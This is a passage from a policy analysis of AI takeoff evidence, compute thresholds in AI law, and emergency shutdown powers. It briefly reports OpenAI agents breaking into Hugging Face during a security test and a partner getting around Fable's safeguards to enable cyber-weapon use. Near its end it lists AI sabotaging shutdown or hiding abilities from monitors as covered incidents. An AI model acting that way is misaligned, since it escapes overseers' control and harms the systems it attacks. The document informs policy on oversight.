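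Increasing task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Part of AI's earlier growth in time horizons was therefore less impressive than it looked. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises much more regularly with task length, so this matters less for recent models.

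Long time horizons are also difficult to forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but the two are not really comparable because METR had changed the tasks by then.

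The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November, its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. A single record does not establish a new trend, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it the same month.

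### Checkable tasks and everyday work

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in those two fields. Another test, in which models could not use external tools, showed no acceleration, though there was too little earlier data to rule it out.

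It is harder to check whether a research question is a good one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level.

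Ordinary office work also remains difficult for AI models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data OpenAI and Google have published on their employees' use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolations gave the best models as of 1 September a time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the internal figures about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gap is still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

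These figures probably understate AI's abilities. Some failures may be on tasks nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent reliability at any length. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both findings can be true if the system often completes long tasks but fails at more than a fifth of much shorter ones. Such a system can still speed up research if people can discard its failures with little effort, but it is too unreliable to run a laboratory alone.

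### AI's contribution to AI research

In a June 2026 post, "When AI Builds Itself", Anthropic argued that AI was starting to build its own successors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, up from a few percent before early 2025. It also said its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought these figures showed a helpful technology and not "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

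The critics are right that the amount of code is a poor measure of the pace of research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI lets them write it eight times as fast. Their work as a whole then goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. OpenAI reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to increase by less than either, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

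In September, Anthropic published a broader estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it is fairly weak evidence by itself. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

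The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

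The 1.9 estimate depends a lot on how METR analysed the scores. Other ways of analysing them gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

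The AI Futures Project interprets METR's results as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This is compatible with Anthropic's 26 percent. If progress depended only on completing research work, and Claude did its share instantly, a 1.7-fold speed-up would require Anthropic's staff to finish the remaining 74 percent in about a fifth less time than before. That seems plausible, since AI also helps with work that people lead.

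A randomised experiment can measure AI's effect more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covers only one task, whose result a computer can measure. It also compares two AI models, so it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

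Anthropic's voluntary safety policy already depends on such measurements. It sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is reached when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's stock-market filing stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that these models posed little catastrophic risk. A legal trigger with the same definition would be hard to apply, because officials would have to choose between estimates such as 1.4 and 1.9 while much of the evidence was secret.

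### Has progress jumped?

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate it equals, and by this measure recent advances look modest. Fable 5.2's five-point gain on the Epoch index equals about a third of a year of progress at the earlier rate, and even the transformer may have equaled only about two years.

The results from Anthropic could still include a smaller jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an informal reanalysis, suggests that scores rose suddenly when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and then kept rising 1.63 times as fast as before. METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation, but dprkay thinks a jump combined with a steeper trend fits the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a one-off gain, perhaps from training a larger model, would not recur every few months, while a steeper trend would keep widening the gap.

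METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR also thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. A future jump is still possible, because a new algorithm could have a much larger effect than any so far. But on this evidence, someone who justifies a ban by predicting a sudden jump is relying mainly on theory.

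### When feedback becomes an explosion

AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to calculate when it would cause one. Its central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In the model, more effective compute lets AI automate more tasks. This automation speeds up research on chips and algorithms and attracts investment, which increases effective compute further. Davidson's three-year estimate for takeoff depended heavily on how much additional effective compute it would take to automate all cognitive work, which nobody knew.

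Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reduces the question to one number:

R = χa / σ

Here, a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of AI research, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model. The last term, σ, is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1.

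Suppose an improvement could make research 10 percent more productive, but only 60 percent of that gain reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 5 percent harder. R is then the 6 percent gain divided by 5 percent, or 1.2. If each cycle multiplies the effect by R, the effect is about six times as large after ten cycles. If AI produces more code than people can review, so that only 40 percent of the gain reaches the next model, R falls to 0.8 and only about a tenth of the effect remains after ten cycles.

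Delay limits how fast the feedback can run. If R is 2 and an improvement takes six months to return as better research, its effect can double at most once every six months, however many researchers the company adds. If a 60-day waiting period added to this delay, the doubling time would rise to about eight months. In Burtsev's model, the wait would not bring R below 1, but a rule that lowered χ could, for example by requiring people to review AI's work thoroughly before the company used it.

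Burtsev also calculates how long takeoff would last under different values of a. In this calculation, ability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Research becomes harder as AI approaches the limit, and the delay is six months. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 2050.

| Gain from feedback, a | Highest value of R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
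|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the model, and no one has measured a or σ directly. Still, raising a from 0.5 to 15 in the model brings AGI forward by about 17 years but shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence from 53 years to five months. Surveys about when AGI will arrive are therefore weak evidence about takeoff speed.

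The model also shows why a steep benchmark trend cannot establish whether R is above 1. Many people and chips could produce fast progress while R stayed below 1, and progress could still look ordinary after R passed 1. When a is 3, R rises only slightly above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, yet the feedback brings AGI forward by eleven years.

Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Each company's R is 0.7 on its own, but each unit leads to 1.1 more across the two companies, so the effect grows. A regulator that examined each company separately could miss this.

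Shortages of chips and electricity could slow even a strong feedback loop. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. If the world had just enough computing power for AGI and the supply grew by about 28 percent a year, reaching that level would take about 18 years. If the supply doubled every six months, as in Gan's model of a pause, it would take a little over three years. Better algorithms could shorten either period by reducing the computation needed.

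Economists who hold a strong version of the bottleneck view expect extra research labour to make little difference unless computing power also grows faster, because experiments compete for the same chips. METR's assessment has led Davidson to reject that version. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson notes that extra AI labour had roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic even though the company's compute had not been growing any faster than before. A shortage of compute could still matter later, especially if some new algorithms work only at larger scales.

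Davidson now thinks full automation of AI research is closer than previously estimated, but that an intelligence explosion afterwards is only moderately more likely. The strongest new evidence is that a moderate improvement in AI adds a lot of research labour. There is less evidence that this labour can replace scarce compute, or that extra research effort will keep producing equally large improvements. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

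### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

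They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to work on, gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their detailed model gives February 2027 if they keep only the scenarios that match METR's estimate for November, and a later date if those scenarios must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

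This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. The model may have been badly wrong, but this surprise is also a reason to suspect that METR's uncertain estimate is too high.

The group's earlier *AI 2027* scenario described a takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the same takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, leaving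 aside any speed-up from AI's own research.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. A legislator who accepted Erdil's forecasts would still face a one-in-five chance of an explosion within little more than two years, which is less time than many laws take to come into force.

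### Observations that would separate the views

The most useful test is whether research output rises in step with AI's share of the work. Suppose Claude's share grows from 26 to 80 percent. If AI works almost instantly and nothing else holds research back, the speed-up should grow from about 1.35-fold to fivefold. If Anthropic's models instead keep improving at only about twice the old rate, something else must be limiting research, such as scarce chips, slow experiments or human judgement. That would support the view that takeoff will be gradual even after AI does most of the work.

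Researchers can also compare how much successive models speed up research. If each equal gain in ability adds a larger speedup than the last, feedback is getting stronger. If the added speedup shrinks, new ideas are getting harder to find or fewer of AI's contributions are reaching the next model. METR could repeat its randomised experiment with each new model and include tasks such as choosing a research direction. If METR's staff began to find AI-designed evaluations useful, that would be strong evidence for the AI Futures Project's view, because judgement is the part of research where AI is still weakest.

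A change in the supply of chips would also test how much AI progress depends on compute. If a company's computing power stopped growing but its models kept improving at an increasing rate, compute would matter less than many economists believe. But the company could be copying improvements from competitors with more chips, so researchers would need to compare several developers.

Most of this evidence is inside AI companies. OpenAI's second report on the subject, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports how much AI its researchers use and how they spend their time separately from results such as experiments and test scores. Comparable reports from every large developer would show whether greater use of AI leads to better models or mainly to more code. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI. This gap is serious because the strongest evidence of acceleration comes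 from Anthropic.

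## Does training compute still pick out the right models?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This raises a problem for frontier AI laws in Europe and the United States, which use the number of operations in training to determine which models they cover. That number is a good way to identify the right models only if more compute reliably produces more capability and the relationship changes slowly enough for lawmakers to keep up.

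### Why regulators chose compute

Compute is easier for a government to control than the other inputs to AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that people can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can locate and withhold. A few companies also dominate key steps in making chips.

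Large training runs are hard to hide. By the figures in Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. It would need about 10,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a developer has to run thousands of chips at once. Cloud companies that rent out chips can check the total number of operations without seeing how the model works.

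Developers can estimate training compute in advance with a common rule of thumb, which is to multiply the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can therefore require tighter security before there is a model to test.

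The link between compute and risk is looser. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly regularly, a pattern called a scaling law. Lower error usually brings more ability, and more ability usually brings more risk. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.9 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be about 0.73, and compute would account for only about half of the variation in risk.

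### The thresholds in law

| Law or proposal | Threshold, in operations | What follows for the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and red teaming | Revoked in January 2025 |
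| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Disclosure duties, with more for large developers | State law |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, with more for large developers | Revised since |

The EU only presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users. This power matters because a leading model can fall below the threshold, as DeepSeek-R1 did in January 2025 with only about 4 × 10²⁴ training operations.

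The compute threshold stayed the same in 2026, but its legal consequences grew. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

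In the United States, the debate is about whether to lower the threshold. The three state laws and the Great American AI Act draft all set it at 10²⁶ operations (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that Anthropic's draft bill would treat models above 10²⁵ as frontier models and eventually cover much smaller startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A 10²⁵ threshold would be about a hundredth of that.

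### A first filter

Heim and Koessler would use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and then capability tests to decide what their developers must do. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models a year and a thorough evaluation takes one team two weeks. Testing every model would occupy about 40 teams all year. If 30 models cross the compute threshold, testing only those would occupy little more than one team, but would leave the other 970 untested.

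Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more reversible the duty attached to it should be. A compute threshold can reasonably trigger notification, testing and precautionary security, as long as a developer can drop the precautions if tests find little danger. It should not by itself determine whether a company may release a model.

Much of Sacks's complaint depends on what requirements a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would trigger. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of that size cost about $7 million in rented computing power. A startup that can pay this can probably also afford to notify the government, but a six-month licensing review could ruin it.

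### How a fixed number drifts

A fixed compute threshold can identify either the most capable current models or every model with a particular dangerous ability. These two purposes soon need different thresholds, because developers keep using more compute while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability.

The table starts with a frontier model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2023. It assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler give for the period since 2010. It also assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the estimate MIRI used in its draft treaty.

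| Year | Largest training run | Compute needed to match the 2023 frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

By 2026, a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ operations would be 64 times too low to single out the largest models and 27 times too high to cover every model as capable as those its drafters had worried about. A higher initial threshold only postpones these problems. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is well below SB 53's threshold and barely above the EU's.

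Nobody has a settled figure for how fast algorithms improve. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found only a few studies of it and no agreement on which measure of performance to use. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that more efficient training may make these definitions less relevant, but gives no rate. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, a developer could reproduce a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations after 40 months. This would take 25 months if the compute needed fell to a third each year, and 12 months if it fell to a tenth.

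Heim and Koessler's case for thresholds assumes something about takeoff, because they expected the relation between compute and risk to shift gradually over a long period. AI-led research could make that assumption false by finding better algorithms faster. If the 1.9-fold acceleration METR measured at Anthropic came entirely from better algorithms and spread to the whole field, the compute needed for a given capability would fall roughly eightfold a year instead of threefold, and the 25 months would shrink to 13. A single discovery could also change the relation suddenly. The transformer may have cut the necessary compute sevenfold, and another advance that large would mean a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would need only 1.4 × 10²⁵.

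### Capability that the count leaves out

A model can also gain ability after its main training run. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving later stages out of the compute count because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run. Yet these stages could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their advice is less suitable now that reinforcement learning drives much of AI's progress. The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the compute total.

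Compute used for reasoning when a model is run is harder to include. A model can work through a problem at length, or try it many times and keep the best answer. If it solves a hard problem in 20 percent of attempts, making ten independent attempts raises its chance of success to 89 percent without extra training, provided a computer can recognise a correct solution. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, US and British thresholds all ignore this kind of compute, and suggests that it might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. Running a thousand copies of a model as a group of agents also adds nothing to the legal count.

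But users must pay for this extra ability each time they use it. Someone who needs ten attempts at each task pays for all ten, which limits how widely a poorly funded attacker can use the method. Cloud companies could also record heavy use and check their customers' identities. Ansari thinks the technology for much of this already exists, but that none of it would be adequate against a hostile state running its own models. Monitoring individual queries also threatens users' privacy much more than counting training operations does.

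Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability, because a small model trained on a large model's answers benefits from the large model's training compute without counting it in its own total. Suppose the large model took 10²⁷ operations and the small one takes 5 × 10²⁴, including the compute used to generate the answers. The small model stays below both the EU and Californian thresholds, even if it inherits a dangerous skill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators rely on companies' reported figures and have no independent technical way to check whether someone has avoided a threshold through distillation or by splitting up a training run.

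### Thresholds an agency can revise

Giving an agency the power to change the threshold may not be enough to correct drift, because companies want predictable duties and any change creates winners and losers. Article 51 of the AI Act, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, already requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission hesitated to do so in 2026.

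American legislators have been reluctant to delegate this power. An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The draft Great American AI Act would have required annual recommendations on its definitions, starting in 2028. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months.

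The agency also needs the power to change the right part of the definition. Under one version of SB 1047, described in an analysis by the same Assembly committee, a new Frontier Model Division would have set the compute threshold from 2027. But the division could not have changed the bill's $100 million cost test, so the bill would not have covered DeepSeek-R1 even if the division had lowered the compute threshold to zero.

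Raising the compute threshold keeps the rules focused on the frontier, but models with older dangerous abilities then escape oversight. Lowering it keeps those abilities covered as smaller models gain them, but brings in more small developers each year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act seems to allow only increases, and *Congress moves at tech pace* asks the Act's sponsors to allow reductions instead. There is less reason to lower the threshold to cover an ability if society has defended against it, for example if hospitals and power companies have fixed the flaws that a 2024 model could exploit.

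A threshold could also move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It would always cover frontier models without an agency having to act. But if one company trained a model with 10²⁸ operations, the rules would not apply to any developer whose models used less than 10²⁷, including some whose models had been dangerous enough to regulate the day before.

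### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold applies when a model can do something specified, such as find and exploit serious software flaws without expert help. It applies however the developer achieved this, so better algorithms and distillation don't make it obsolete. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach with its classified cyber tests.

The main weakness of a capability threshold is timing, because testers need a model that is at least partly trained. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also hard. During a fast takeoff, a company's staff could start using a model before anyone was sure it had crossed the threshold.

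A law can use both compute and capability thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* describes a model bill from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy that would initially class any system trained with at least 10²⁴ operations as "medium-concern". A system would move into the high-concern tier based on its capabilities, regardless of its training compute.

Effective compute adjusts the number of operations used in training to account for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because there is no standard way to calculate it and outsiders would need to know a company's algorithmic secrets to check the result. They think it is better suited to companies' own safety policies.

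### Rules for developers

Legislators can instead choose companies and regulate everything those companies build. SB 53 partly does this, since its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used both compute and company size. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to submit basic reports. A developer that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.

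Company-wide rules suit AI-led research better than model-by-model rules. They can cover internal use, weekly updates and thousands of small experiments without anyone deciding which of these counts as a new model. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act, for instance, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use.

A revenue test alone misses a company that raises billions from investors and sells nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence has a valuation of $32 billion and almost no public presence. The draft Great American AI Act would have placed no obligations on such a company. The FRONTIER Act closed the gap for basic reports by dropping the revenue test at the lowest tier.

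Any threshold based on size will miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous model. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* combines compute, cost, test results, revenue and research spending, but would exempt startups and very small companies. Laws could also cover more of the supply chain. SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that provide computing power (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*), which can see heavy use by customers too small to meet any revenue threshold. California has yet to settle some of these questions for its own law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the state's early design choices, and says the state will also need a response to recursive self-improvement.

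### What each view of takeoff implies

| Expected takeoff | What a training-compute threshold can do | What it needs beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Decide who reports, with a revision every year or so | Rules on use, because dangerous abilities will reach cheap models |
| Fast but continuous | Find the largest training runs in advance and send the models for testing | Capability tests, and company-wide rules for internal use |
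| Driven by AI-led research | Identify a few leading developers, but say little about how capable their models are | Company-wide rules and records of total compute |
| Possibly a sudden jump | Forbid large runs, if the limit is far below the expected danger | Limits on research that makes training cheaper |

The threshold works best when takeoff is fast but continuous. New dangers would then usually appear first in the largest models, which only a handful of companies can train, and a regulator would know about those training runs before they started. The threshold does not have to be precise. 10²⁶ is a tenth of the compute used at the frontier, so it still catches every leading model, and requiring notifications from a few extra developers adds little burden. Early notice gives the regulator time to prepare before cheaper models catch up, though perhaps only a year if AI is speeding up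 research.

In a gradual takeoff, agencies have time to revise the compute threshold, but dangerous capabilities also have time to spread to models that anyone can train. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations would have little reason to base much regulation on compute, beyond a reporting requirement that helps governments follow the technology.

If AI capabilities could jump suddenly, choosing a limit on training compute is close to guesswork. Four proposals for international agreements would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). This thousandfold range is not surprising if one new algorithm could change how much compute is dangerous. That possibility is also why MIRI wants to restrict algorithm research.

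If AI comes to do most AI research, a regulator will learn more from a company's total computing power than from the size of any one training run, because total computing power limits how many AI systems the company can have doing research and how many experiments they can carry out. Executive Order 14110 required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity as well as on individual models. A register of large clusters would stay accurate even if a new algorithm made every compute threshold for individual models obsolete.

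## Emergency powers to stop a model

A register of large computing clusters would also help officials in an emergency, because they cannot stop a model without knowing where it is running. Emergency powers appeal to people who disagree about much else in AI policy. Someone who expects gradual progress can support them as a precaution against an unlikely event, since powers that officials almost never use place little burden on companies. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the main House bill on the subject, supports a shutdown power but thinks AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", according to a Politico article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website. Someone who expects a fast takeoff wants emergency powers because every ordinary procedure might be too slow.

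These two groups would probably design the power differently. The first would want officials to wait for clear evidence of harm before ordering a shutdown and to lift the order soon afterwards, while the second would let them act on a forecast and perhaps keep a model switched off for months. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers are asking for kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when using them would be justified.

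### The order that shut down Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government stopped two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by using export controls rather than a law written for the purpose. A Commerce Department letter on 12 June barred foreign nationals from accessing them, even those in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

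Under export-control law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. No earlier letter had applied to every foreign national in the world.

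Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted people from all other countries too. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one, but a person who sends Fable a prompt never sees its weights or source code. The government could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. However, the same rules exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with enough work.

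Rozenshtein thinks the government's authority is at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. That argument would better support blocking those answers than blocking the whole model. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

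The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. There was no published standard for how serious a problem had to be to justify stopping a model.

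Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). A company called Legion Legaltech had challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

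The episode is good evidence that the government can get a hosted model, one running on its developer's own or rented servers, switched off within hours, but much weaker evidence that officials know when to do so. CEPA, a foreign-policy research organisation, points out that users had no warning or transition period, and that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks took a useful tool away from people defending against them. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, attackers lost very little.

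### The House shutdown bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a power for such emergencies. Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test. News reports presented the bill as a response to the break-in, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had apparently written most of it before the disclosure.

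The bill would give the Homeland Security Department 90 days to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users, or shut the model down completely. A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. If the Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, found that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify the company's compliance and report to Congress.

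Four kinds of event would count as covered incidents:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
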